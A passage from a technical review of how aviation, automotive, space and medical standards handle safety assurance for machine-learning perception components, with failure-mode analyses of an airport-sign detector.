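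EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, applicants can use bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a bound of this kind. With 10,000 independent test images and the same δ, the true miss rate will be within about 1.6 percentage points of the measured one. If the detector misses 4 per cent of those images, the assessment can use 5.6 per cent, which meets the requirement.

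Developers need a large test set that they can't use for training. The images in it also have to be independent, so 10,000 frames from a few taxi runs wouldn't qualify.

If the margin is still too large, EASA gives developers two options. They can constrain the learning process further, for example with a simpler model, but a simpler model may miss more signs even in the training data. Or they can change the system around the model so that it tolerates a higher error rate.

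Under LM-14, applicants must also check the promised bound against the test set. This check is weak when the bound is loose. If the promised gap between a detector's training and test miss rates is less than 23 points, the detector would pass even if its miss rate rose from 4 per cent in training to 25 per cent in testing. Even a tight bound covers only new inputs from the same source as the old ones, so it would not apply to a new airport with different lighting.

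In 2024 EASA expected Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, to help with these problems. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the project's subjects as generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms and models. Issue 02 already draws on the project's interim report. One method from that report, principal component analysis, reduces each example to two or three numbers that can be plotted, and an empty area in the plot may reveal a condition missing from the data. Another method checks how similar the training and test sets are.

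Such tools can help developers find gaps, but they can't establish that none remain. For example, if the dataset has no photographs of signs in snow, the plot may not show a gap where those images should be. The project concluded that completeness has to be assessed case by case, with several methods and usually a great deal of expert judgement.

### Criticality limits and the draft industry standard

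EASA initially restricts how critical a learned component can be, because experience is limited and some means of compliance don't exist yet. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has set similar limits for its draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The table compares them. DALs apply to aircraft. SWAL and AL are scales for air traffic software, and level 1 is the strictest on both.

| | EASA Issue 02, supervised learning | EASA Issue 02, unsupervised learning | Draft ED-324/ARP6983, August 2025 |
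|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | C or lower | D | C or lower |
| Air traffic, SWAL | 3 or lower | 4 | 2 or lower |
| Air traffic, AL | 4 or lower | 5 | 3 or lower |
| Unsupervised learning | – | Covered | Not covered |
| Learning in service | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not covered |

For supervised learning on aircraft, the draft standard's limits agree with EASA's. Both would allow the sign detector as an alert, and perhaps with an emergency stop that the pilot can override, but not on an aircraft with no pilot. For air traffic control, the draft allows one level higher than EASA on both scales, so a developer could follow the standard at SWAL 2 and still be outside what EASA said in 2024 it would accept.

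EASA also doesn't let engineers get around its limit by assigning lower assurance levels to items inside an ML constituent. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes give two independent components a lower level than the function they jointly perform, since both would have to fail. EASA's restriction is reasonable as long as it is hard to show that two networks fail independently.

The standard's procedure starts with a functional hazard assessment. SAE International and EUROCAE say that developers can't use the standard if the assessment results in a stricter level than those in the table. Otherwise, the severity of the effect on safety determines which objectives apply and what evidence developers must produce. System-level requirements govern the model's performance, the quality of its data and the development process. The committee was still revising the number of objectives in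 2025.

Conventional system development gives way to the new process at the ML constituent, which can contain several hardware and software items or be only part of one. This boundary lets manufacturers keep their existing standards for everything around the constituent. It also means the draft doesn't replace the safety assessment, which remains at system level.

An applicant could meet the draft's objectives and still have work to do for EASA. The committee treats a deployed model as software that either qualifies or doesn't, while EASA wants applicants to convert measured performance into failure probabilities where the assessment is quantitative. Issue 02 also covers information security and human factors, which the first edition of the standard will not. The committee has set up separate groups for both.

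The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the objectives without them.

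### EASA's proposals since 2025

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law on AI. The specifications cover ethics, human factors and AI assurance, and apply to AI that helps a person or shares a task with one (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

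Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that applicants would need a comprehensive risk assessment before requesting authorisation to use AI in any aviation context. This adds little for the maker of an aircraft braking system, who must already assess risk. It would probably matter more in fields such as maintenance, training and airport operations. EASA noted in 2024 that these fields had no guidance on an initial safety assessment, and planned to develop an AI-specific risk assessment for them through the same rulemaking. A company selling a camera system that finds debris on runways, for example, would then have a defined process to follow. Halldale also quotes EASA as keeping an initial limit on criticality and a ban on continuous learning in safety-related systems.

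On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be at a remote location or absent. This extension matters for hazard ratings because the sign detector's minor rating depends on having a pilot in the cockpit.

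Proposed Issue 03 could also change how severity determines the assurance level. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes a provision for "net safety benefit". EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one if the applicant can show that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic hazards or take the level below a set minimum, and an EASA board would decide each case.

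There is a good argument for lowering the assurance level of a system that could prevent accidents. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. A detector that catches most of the signs a distracted pilot overlooks may be worth having even if it misses some, and an expensive approval process could keep it off the aircraft. But at a lower assurance level, developers don't have to look as hard for errors, so there is less evidence about how the system fails. Applicants need that evidence to show that the benefit outweighs the harm. The case would be much stronger if the benefit had been measured in service. mefby reports that EASA also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. Such a trial could show how often the detector misses several signs in a row.

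Neither EASA proposal was final in September 2026. The comment period for NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, and EASA still had to respond to the comments. Ryan described the second proposal, which would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, as still to come. EASA had planned to publish that proposal in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

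## What standards for road vehicles and other sectors require

Carmakers also have to deal with detectors that miss signs even though nothing in them is broken. They had a standard for this kind of harm before ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published guidance on AI in vehicles. The automotive documents therefore offer more guidance than EASA's on tracing a wrong output to its cause.

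### How three standards divide the problem

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns the risk that an electrical or electronic system harms someone through a random or systematic malfunction. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which is roughly equivalent to aviation's functional hazard assessment. They rate each hazardous event on severity (S0 to S3), how often the driving situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (controllability, C0 to C3).

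These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which works like a DAL except that D is the strictest level and A the least strict. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table, in which the level depends on the sum of the ratings. If no rating is zero, a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM (quality management), which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

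ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It deals with *functional insufficiencies*, which can cause harm even when nothing is broken. Simkin (2021) distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, such as a specification that doesn't mention temporary signs, from insufficiencies of performance, such as a detector that can't find a sign against a bright background. Either can stay harmless until a *triggering condition* exposes it. For the airport-sign detector, low sun is a triggering condition, while at noon the same weakness is present but has no effect.

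ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It does not cover the vehicle's hazard analysis, which engineers do under the other standards. They then pass the resulting safety requirements down to the ML constituent, which ISO calls an AI system.

The standards that apply depend on the function. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a model that estimates a battery's charge, and would add ISO 21448 for a system with complex sensors such as cameras. According to the paper, conventional pre-processing stays under ISO 26262 even when it is inside the ML constituent. For cars that drive themselves without a driver as backup, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points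 to a further specification, ISO/TS 5083, which covers the safety of the whole driving system.

### From requirements to operation under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, describes how developers begin by refining the safety requirements they receive from the vehicle's engineers. Each refined requirement must trace back to either something the engineers supplied, such as a critical scenario, or a possible cause of an insufficiency. If the component meets its requirements for only some inputs, the developers must tell the engineers.

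Developers do a separate safety analysis of the dataset. They look for gaps in the data that could make the constituent violate a safety requirement, find out why the gaps exist, and write data requirements to prevent or mitigate them. During verification, they test components separately where they can, then test the whole constituent. Every test needs a pass/fail criterion. Developers then validate that the constituent meets its safety requirements inside the larger system.

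Clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety analysis of the constituent. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the analysis aims to detect faults and errors that could violate the safety requirements, find their causes, and support measures against them. Suitable methods include fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP (which uses guide words such as "no" and "late" to find deviations) and STPA (which looks for unsafe control actions).

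The analysis also starts from test results. Skoglund and colleagues explain that if a test reveals an error, developers estimate its effect on safety, look for its root cause and decide how to prevent, detect or control it. Depending on the cause, they may have to change the safety requirements, the dataset, the model or the development process. The route from test results back to these earlier decisions is clearer here than in EASA's nine-step procedure.

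Familiar failure modes can also apply to learned components. In their battery example, Skoglund and colleagues treat the charge estimator as a sensor and take its failure modes from ISO 26262: a reading can be out of range, offset, stuck at a plausible value or oscillating. They pay particular attention to readings that are too low, which they associate with the worst hazard, gas from the battery entering the cabin. They don't list poor training data as a failure mode because it is a possible cause of the ones above.

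After release, developers collect field data, evaluate new risks and periodically review the safety argument. Any constituent they modify needs approval again before it goes back into use.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project has to argue that its own risk is acceptable. The standard sets no general limit because, ISO explains, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements of that kind. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) offers further test methods but has no mandatory requirements.

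### BSI's stop-sign example

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a self-driving car that reads road signs. A neural network draws a box around each sign in a camera image and classifies the sign by type. The car adds the result to a database of nearby objects, which its decision software uses to control driving.

The network can cause a hazard in three ways. If it misses a stop sign, the car may not stop. If it detects a stop sign that isn't there, the car may brake suddenly and a vehicle behind may hit it. If it puts a real sign in the wrong place, the car may brake for a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway.

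The vehicle-level analysis first determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From the number of stop signs on a typical 1,000 miles, engineers can work out the permitted probability of missing any one of them. They also consider how many images the decision software needs and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. This leads to three safety requirements for the network:

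- detect stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of the sign
- correctly report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of images where there isn't one
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position

Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of misses or show how it leads to 95 per cent, so readers can't check the link between the requirement and the hazard. The decision software must also handle the many errors that the percentages allow. At ten images a second, an error rate of 1 per cent would produce a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. Misses could also cluster on particular signs, so that the network meets the 95 per cent figure but misses one sign in twenty in every image.

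The next step combines the three safety requirements into one performance requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the network finds more real signs, reports fewer false ones and places its boxes more accurately. A second requirement applies the same threshold across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and to partly hidden or damaged signs.

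A network can pass the combined-score threshold and still violate one of the original requirements. One that made no false reports but missed 8 per cent of the signs could score 0.92, even though the first safety requirement is to find 95 per cent of them. Hawkins says developers have to justify the threshold against all three requirements, but describes a check only for position.

Most of the insufficiencies in the example are in the data. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, all from German roads, but the car is meant for Britain. Checks against the data requirements found four problems:

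| Problem in the dataset | Correction |
|---|---|
| Signs that don't apply on British roads | Remove them |
| Too few images of some wildlife warnings | Merge these warnings into one class |
| Too many speed-limit signs | Use only some of the images |
| Too few images of heavy rain | Add synthetic images |

Removing German signs doesn't supply missing British ones. Another data requirement, for images of every viable combination of the listed conditions, is hard to satisfy. There are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, making 1,728 combinations. If every class of sign needs an image of each combination, that is about 74,000 images, more than the original dataset contains. Some combinations can't occur, but even if only half could, the dataset would average fewer than two images per combination for each class.

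For verification, people who had not developed the model prepared a separate dataset that included especially difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached a level of 0.5. This is useful evidence of the model's limit, but Hawkins doesn't relate that level to the "high" fog in the requirement. Verification was also supposed to show that the network could spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but Hawkins gives no measurements of human drivers.

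The example covers one round of development and doesn't work through safety analysis or operation. To complete it, developers would have to find out how often the car would drive in thicker fog and why the model fails in it. More real images of fog might help if the training set had too few. If the sign doesn't show up in the camera's images at all, developers would have to add another sensor or, as Hawkins suggests, limit the car to lighter fog.

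### Burton's causal model

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets out the steps by which a flaw in data or training can lead to a hazard. The model adapts an older account of how faults in computer systems become failures. Applied to the airport-sign detector, it looks like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause in the data, training or design | The training set has few images with a low sun |
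| Insufficiency in the model | The detector can't find signs against a bright background |
| Triggering condition | The aircraft taxis towards a low sun |
| Wrong output from the model | The detector answers "no sign" for image after image |
| Failure of the ML constituent | Post-processing can't compensate, so the constituent doesn't confirm the sign |
| Hazard | The crew gets no alert |

Engineers can intervene at any of these steps. They could collect more low-sun images, train a different model, have the aircraft avoid taxiing towards the sun, or add a second sensor.

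Burton also gives a condition for acceptable safety. Developers state their assumptions about the operating environment, *A*, and what the constituent guarantees when they hold, *G*. The constituent is acceptable if

P(G | A) = P(A and G) / P(A) ≥ AC

where AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantee holds. Inputs outside the assumptions don't count.

In the earlier example of two airports, the detector at airport B misses 40 per cent of sign images, 30 per cent because of low sun and 10 per cent because of shadow. If the developers assume that nobody will use the system in low sun, only 70 per cent of the images count and the failure rate drops to 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14 per cent, even though the network is the same. The lower figure is legitimate only if something stops crews from relying on the system in low sun, and Burton notes that developers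 need a separate argument that their assumptions hold in operation.

Burton considers a failure rate measured on a sample insufficient on its own and adds three other kinds of evidence:

- tests of the model's insufficiencies, including whether its errors come in runs
- measures in operation, judged by the share of dangerous errors they catch
- measures during design, such as better training data

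Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector shows why developers need more than one kind of measure. If the detector misses pedestrians because its training didn't cover enough situations, Burton suggests more balanced training data and a comparison with other sensors. If it reports pedestrians who aren't there because the environment has changed since training, Burton lists only a check for unfamiliar inputs during operation, and no measure during design.

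The causal model is a sensible way to organise an investigation, but it doesn't establish the cause of any particular error. A detector may miss signs in low sun because of its training data, its architecture or the camera, and people can't tell which by inspecting the network's weights. Developers would have to test each explanation, for instance by adding low-sun images to the training data and checking whether the detector misses fewer signs. Burton acknowledges that inferring safety from such evidence still takes a "leap of faith", and calls for experiments to show which measurements predict dangerous failures.

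### Hazards from components rated QM

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that engineers often overlook insufficiencies in perception components because ISO 26262 gives them a QM rating. Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while remaining responsible for the car. Its perception system must detect whether the car is on a motorway, and may wrongly offer the feature on a similar road nearby. If the driver accepts, the car could follow a bad path out of its lane and hit something.

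The ISO 26262 analysis rates this event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The total is 6, so the result is QM (quality management). The ISO 21448 analysis gives the same severity and controllability ratings. Because both are above zero, the engineers have to assess the residual risk, regardless of exposure.

It makes sense to treat exposure differently for random faults and functional insufficiencies. A random fault causes this accident only if it occurs on the wrong kind of road, so the risk is lower if cars rarely use such roads. A functional insufficiency can be triggered by the road itself. If the road confuses the perception system, the car may make the same mistake every time it goes there.

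The example shows that a QM rating doesn't rule out a hazard, but it doesn't show that this hazard is common or unacceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion and don't measure it. Their complaint is mainly that engineers skip an assessment ISO 21448 already requires, but they give no figures on how many do.

They then derive detailed requirements as a proof of concept, and some are hard to reconcile. The perception system must classify the car's location correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors among the 180,000 classifications made in ten hours. An assessor who saw only the accuracy figure could tell very little about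 whether the system met the stricter limit.

Safety engineers would likewise have to reconsider the airport-sign detector's minor rating if crews began to rely on the alerts.

### Industrial, space and medical requirements

Many industries use IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard on which ISO 26262 is based. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, discusses how to use AI with such standards. It is a technical report, so it offers information rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged.

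TR 5469 suggests classifying AI by its use and by its technology. The highest usage level is for AI that can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system, such as a camera that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. The lowest is for AI that can't affect a safety function. The scheme allows a model to keep learning in service only at this lowest level.

On the technology scale, existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no methods are yet known that would reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III. Deep-learning models usually belong in Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them can be Class I. The boundary between II and III therefore matters most for a neural network, and engineers could easily disagree about which side a model falls on, because that depends on whether they think the available methods are good enough.

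ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period for a draft of it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

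In space projects, how critical software is depends on how severe its failure would be and what backups are available. Software is in category A, the highest, if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing else could compensate. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) excludes category A software. A suitable hardware backup, operating procedure or second program can lower the main software to category B, which the handbook covers. But a software backup is itself in category A, so the handbook doesn't support using a learned model for it.

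ECSS recommends an FMEA as a minimum. Developers can extend it to a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which also considers the probability of each failure mode. The handbook gives advice on data and training elsewhere, but for the FMEA it assumes that training has no safety-relevant aspects and treats the model as the smallest unit of software. Developers can see how missing an object would affect a spacecraft, but they need something like Burton's model to trace the error to a gap in the training data.

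Manufacturers of medical devices follow ISO 14971. They identify hazards in normal use, foreseeable misuse and fault conditions, and trace the events that could expose someone to each hazard. For example, a model that checks photographs for skin cancer could miss a tumour, and the patient could then go without treatment. Manufacturers estimate the probability and severity of the harm. If they can't estimate the probability, they list the possible consequences and evaluate the risk from those.

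IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, requires manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 1 when they assign the software's safety class. Aviation engineers instead enter a probability of zero for software failure in a fault tree. Both conventions avoid estimating a failure rate for software, but the medical one makes manufacturers consider the consequences of a failure.

The American medical-device association AAMI and the British standards body BSI published guidance in 2023 on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guidance keeps the standard's risk-management process and adds problems to look for, such as biased or incomplete data, users who trust the output too much, and models that change after release. In the skin-cancer example, the manufacturer would have to consider whether the model misses more tumours on dark skin because the training set had too few examples.

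The table compares the documents. TR 5469 and the ECSS handbook give guidance, so their rows describe what they recommend.

| Document | What developers identify | Whether they need a probability | Evidence from the lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions, and the faults that cause them | For random hardware faults, but not for software mistakes | Requirements, design, verification and tests suited to the ASIL |
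| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies, triggering conditions and foreseeable misuse | Often. Burton describes the acceptance criteria as quantitative, while Abbaspour and colleagues also allow qualitative ones | Simulation, track tests and road tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of the ML constituent and their causes, including gaps in the data | Where the vehicle's safety requirements set a numerical target, alongside qualitative arguments | Requirements, datasets, training, verification, safety analysis and field data |
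| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | The usage level, technology class and relevant risk factors | No set failure rate. Developers choose metrics and thresholds for each case | Data acquisition, training, testing and monitoring |
| ECSS handbook | Failure modes of each module and their effects on the system | Only for an FMECA | Mission requirements, model evaluation and system tests |
| ISO 14971 and its AI guidance | Hazards, sequences of events and possible harm | Yes, for harm, unless they can't estimate it | Risk-management records, data quality, checks on risk controls and experience after release |

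## Listing failure modes from the ways an output can be wrong

Most of these standards call for a list of failure modes but leave engineers to work out much of it. Engineers usually adapt two older methods, FMEA and HAZOP. In a HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, they apply every guide word to every part of a design, so they consider deviations they might otherwise have missed. The two methods combine well because guide words can suggest the failure modes that an FMEA then analyses.

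*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) divides an FMEA into four stages: identifying the failure modes, establishing the causes and effects of each, ranking them by risk and dealing with the worst. For a mechanical part, analysts use knowledge of how the part works to identify its failure modes. A neural network's weights don't reveal its failure modes to a reader, so analysts list the ways its output could differ from what the system needs. ECSS notes that they can do this without knowing how the developers will implement the model, so they can write the list before training begins.

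### Stating the function

The analyst starts by stating precisely what the ML constituent should do. In Pai's version of the braking system, it should confirm a sign when the detector finds one in at least six of the twelve images. His figures for the aircraft also set a time limit. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres under maximum braking. That leaves about 19 of the 85 metres available, or 1.2 seconds, for the constituent to collect its images and confirm the sign.

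The function could then read: "While the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots in daylight and clear visibility, confirm a No Entry sign on its route within 1.2 seconds of coming within 85 metres of it, and confirm nothing if there is no such sign." Almost every phrase here suggests a failure mode. An analyst who wrote only "detect No Entry signs" could easily overlook detecting a sign too late or confirming a real sign that applies to another taxiway.

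If the output is a number, the analyst also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, does this for a helicopter system whose model predicts trajectory changes. Such predictions are rarely exact, so he counts one as a failure only if its error exceeds a safety threshold. He lists two failure modes, no output and misleading output. Misleading output includes frozen output, where the model keeps returning the same value. He thinks frozen output can be worth analysing separately because its triggers and means of detection are different.

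### The sign detector's failure modes

The table applies seven guide words suited to perception, plus Dalla Corte's frozen output, to the sign detector's ML constituent. Local effects are those at the constituent's output, and system effects are those on the alert and the crew. The causes are plausible examples that engineers would have to confirm by testing.

| Deviation | Local effect | System effect | Possible causes | Means of detection |
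|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The constituent doesn't confirm a sign that is there | No alert, so a distracted pilot may enter the prohibited area | Low sun, shadow, a dirty lens, too few similar training images | Comparison with an airport map, or later review of recorded video |
| Spurious | It confirms a sign where there is none | An alert without cause. The crew may stop suddenly, and may take later alerts less seriously | Reflections, red vehicles | The pilot looks and sees no sign |
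| Wrong class | It takes another red sign for a No Entry sign | An alert with the wrong meaning | No look-alike signs in the training data, wrong labels | The pilot reads the sign. Testers can also try look-alike signs |
| Wrong position | It confirms a real sign that applies to another taxiway | An alert about a place the aircraft isn't going | A wide camera view, a misaligned camera | Comparison with the map and the aircraft's route |
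| Late | It takes more than 1.2 seconds to confirm the sign | An alert that leaves too little room to stop | Misses while the sign is still small and distant, an overloaded processor | Time stamps, and timing tests on the final hardware |
| Unstable over time | Its confirmation comes and goes | The alert stops and restarts, and the crew may think the danger has passed | Vibration, a partly hidden sign | A log of changes during each approach |
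| Overconfident | It reports high confidence in a wrong answer | A monitor that relies on the confidence value doesn't warn the crew | Unfamiliar inputs, poor calibration | Comparison of confidence with accuracy in tests |
| Frozen | It repeats an old answer whatever the camera sees | No alert at the next sign, or an alert that never stops | Stalled software, a stuck video frame | A counter that must change with every new image |

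A missing alert is the hardest of these to notice during taxiing. A pilot who gets a spurious alert can look up and see that there is no sign, but when an alert is missing, the crew has nothing to check, because silence is also the correct output for most of the journey. An automatic check is therefore most needed for the "absent" row.

The "overconfident" row matters only if some part of the system uses the confidence value. Pai's post-processing counts yes-or-no answers, so the row has no effect in his design. It would matter if the developers added a monitor that switched the alert off whenever confidence was low.

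Analysts also have to consider when errors occur, because the same number of misses can have different effects. Suppose the detector processes ten images a second and misses twelve of the first 24. If it misses every other image, it makes its sixth detection at the twelfth image, just in time. If it misses the first twelve and finds the sign in the next twelve, it makes its sixth detection at the eighteenth image. The alert is then 0.6 seconds late, and the aircraft has travelled another nine metres. For automated driving, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, define sequences of errors and classify them into patterns.

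Errors can also build up slowly. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* describes an older classification that distinguishes sudden failures from gradual ones, and partial failures from complete ones. A camera lens that gets dirtier every day could cause a gradual, partial failure. The detector would miss slightly more signs each week, but there would be no single event to report.

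Pai's calculation of the permitted error rate leaves out several of the causes in the table. He assumes that the camera works normally, that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, that the images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that pre-processing adds nothing unwanted. Each assumption simplifies the calculation but excludes something that could happen at an airport. For each one, the FMEA needs either a row or a reference to the analysis that covers it.

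### Why the same failure can have different severities

The functional hazard assessment rated loss or malfunction of the alert as minor, and all eight deviations have the same rating. Other systems need a more detailed rating, because the effect of a failure can depend on when it happens.

Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, describe a fictional landing aid called Smart Eye. It uses neural networks to find runway lights, surfaces and markings in poor visibility, so that the pilot can decide whether to continue descending. If it finds none of them by the height at which the pilot must decide, the failure is minor. Losing sight of them below that height is major, and below 100 feet it is hazardous. In all three cases the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, but has less room to do so at lower heights.

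The Smart Eye's worst failure is matching what it detects to the wrong known object on the ground. Forsberg and colleagues rate this as catastrophic because the pilot can't detect the error and will follow the guidance, perhaps into the ground. An FMEA with a single row for "wrong detection" would combine this failure with much less serious ones.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same missed or false detection by a self-driving car can be hazardous near the car and harmless far away. Analysts therefore have to split a failure mode whenever its effect changes with the situation.

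### Adapting the methods to perception

The sign detector has only two possible outputs, but a classifier with many classes can be wrong in many more ways. The German road-sign dataset in BSI's example has 43 classes. A classifier could mistake each one for any of the other 42, giving 1,806 possible confusions. An overall error rate counts them all equally, although mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is far more dangerous than mixing up two wildlife warnings.

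Salay, Angus and Czarnecki introduced Classification FMEA for classifiers in 2019. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of self-driving cars. Assessing the risk of each kind of misclassification makes sense, but 1,806 rows would be too many for most teams to analyse carefully. They could shorten the list by grouping signs that require the same response from the car. Confusing two signs in the same group might then need little attention, but confusing "stop" with "continue" would need its own row.

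ECSS's taxonomy is more general. One branch covers a module failing to perform its function, performing it wrongly or performing it at the wrong time. The other covers problems with inputs and outputs: too much or too little data, an incorrect value, a value outside the permitted range, or the wrong type of data. ECSS's example FMEA table applies these categories to a module that calculates pressure, and has columns for causes and effects.

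"Performed wrongly" is too broad for a perception system, since it would cover most of the sign detector's table. The input and output categories are more useful because they help identify faults that a machine-learning specialist might overlook. For example, if post-processing receives eleven results instead of the expected twelve but still needs six detections, it is slightly more likely to miss a sign.

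The handbook's example of a lunar lander shows why analysts also need to examine the training data. A model estimates the distance to the surface so that the lander knows when to fire its boosters. If they fire too late, the lander crashes, while firing too early uses extra fuel but may still allow a safe landing. The handbook lists a dataset with too few examples of some input values as one possible cause of such errors. This conflicts with the handbook's assumption that training has no safety-relevant aspects.

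### CV-HAZOP and the scene in front of the camera

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guide words to everything that affects an image, rather than to the output of a particular system. They followed information from the light source through the air to the objects, then through the camera's optics and electronics to the algorithm. This gave them seven "locations", which they described with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the air or the texture of an object. They chose HAZOP over FMEA because HAZOP works when little is known about the system at the start and its guide words help people think of problems.

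They used the seven standard HAZOP guide words and added others for space and time. "No" applied to an object's texture, for instance, means a uniform surface, which gives a stereo system nothing to match between its two cameras. "More" applied to a light source's intensity means too much light, which can overexpose the objects it falls on. For an airport-sign detector, "where else" applied to the direction of light could mean a low sun shining into the camera.

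The 17 guide words and 52 parameters gave 884 combinations to consider. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, and the final checklist had 947 entries. At least three of the authors worked on each location, and the contributors then compared their results. That is a sensible precaution, because the same guide word may prompt different ideas in different people. It also makes the method labour-intensive. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the analysis took nine experts a year.

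Other teams can reuse the checklist and skip most of this work. In a trial, six experts applied it to stereo vision, which calculates distance from a pair of images. They considered 289 entries relevant, rejected 552, and couldn't judge the other 106 from the existing test data. They then looked for the relevant hazards in three widely used datasets. The KITTI street scenes contained the most, with 76, or about 26 per cent. All three datasets lacked many of the hazards caused by interacting light sources, the air and the camera's sensor.

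Zendel and colleagues also tested whether these hazards made images harder to process. They ran six stereo algorithms on the three datasets and compared error rates in the areas the experts had marked with those across the whole image. In all 18 combinations, the error rate was higher in the marked areas, at 1.05 to 2.23 times the whole-image rate. Boxes of the same size at random positions had error rates similar to the whole image, so the size of the marked areas doesn't explain the difference.

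This is good evidence that the experts could recognise difficult conditions. The evidence is weaker for KITTI, where more than half the pixels had no reference answer. The experiment also couldn't test hazards missing from all the datasets. The six algorithms were hand-designed matching methods, and a neural network might handle a uniform surface well but fail in a condition that those methods would handle. Developers of the sign detector could use the checklist to decide which images to collect, but they would still have to measure which conditions cause the detector to miss signs.

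### Failures in the development process

The sign detector's table is an FMEA of a product. Engineers can also do an FMEA of the process that makes the product, as carmakers do for their production lines. For an ML model, they would ask what could go wrong at each step of development and how that could affect the model.

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues published such an analysis in 2025, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Its template divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists failures and possible controls for each. For example, a test set derived from or dependent on other data can make a model look more reliable than it is, so they recommend collecting an independent one. A model that keeps learning while in use may learn something wrong that nobody tests, so they recommend switching this learning off.

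The template has no separate steps for labelling, splitting the data or converting the model to run on its final hardware. The sign detector's developers would have to add them:

| Development step | What could go wrong | Result | Lifecycle control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | People mark small, distant signs as "no sign" | The detector learns to ignore signs until they are close, so it confirms them late | A written rule for the smallest sign to mark, and a second person who relabels a sample |
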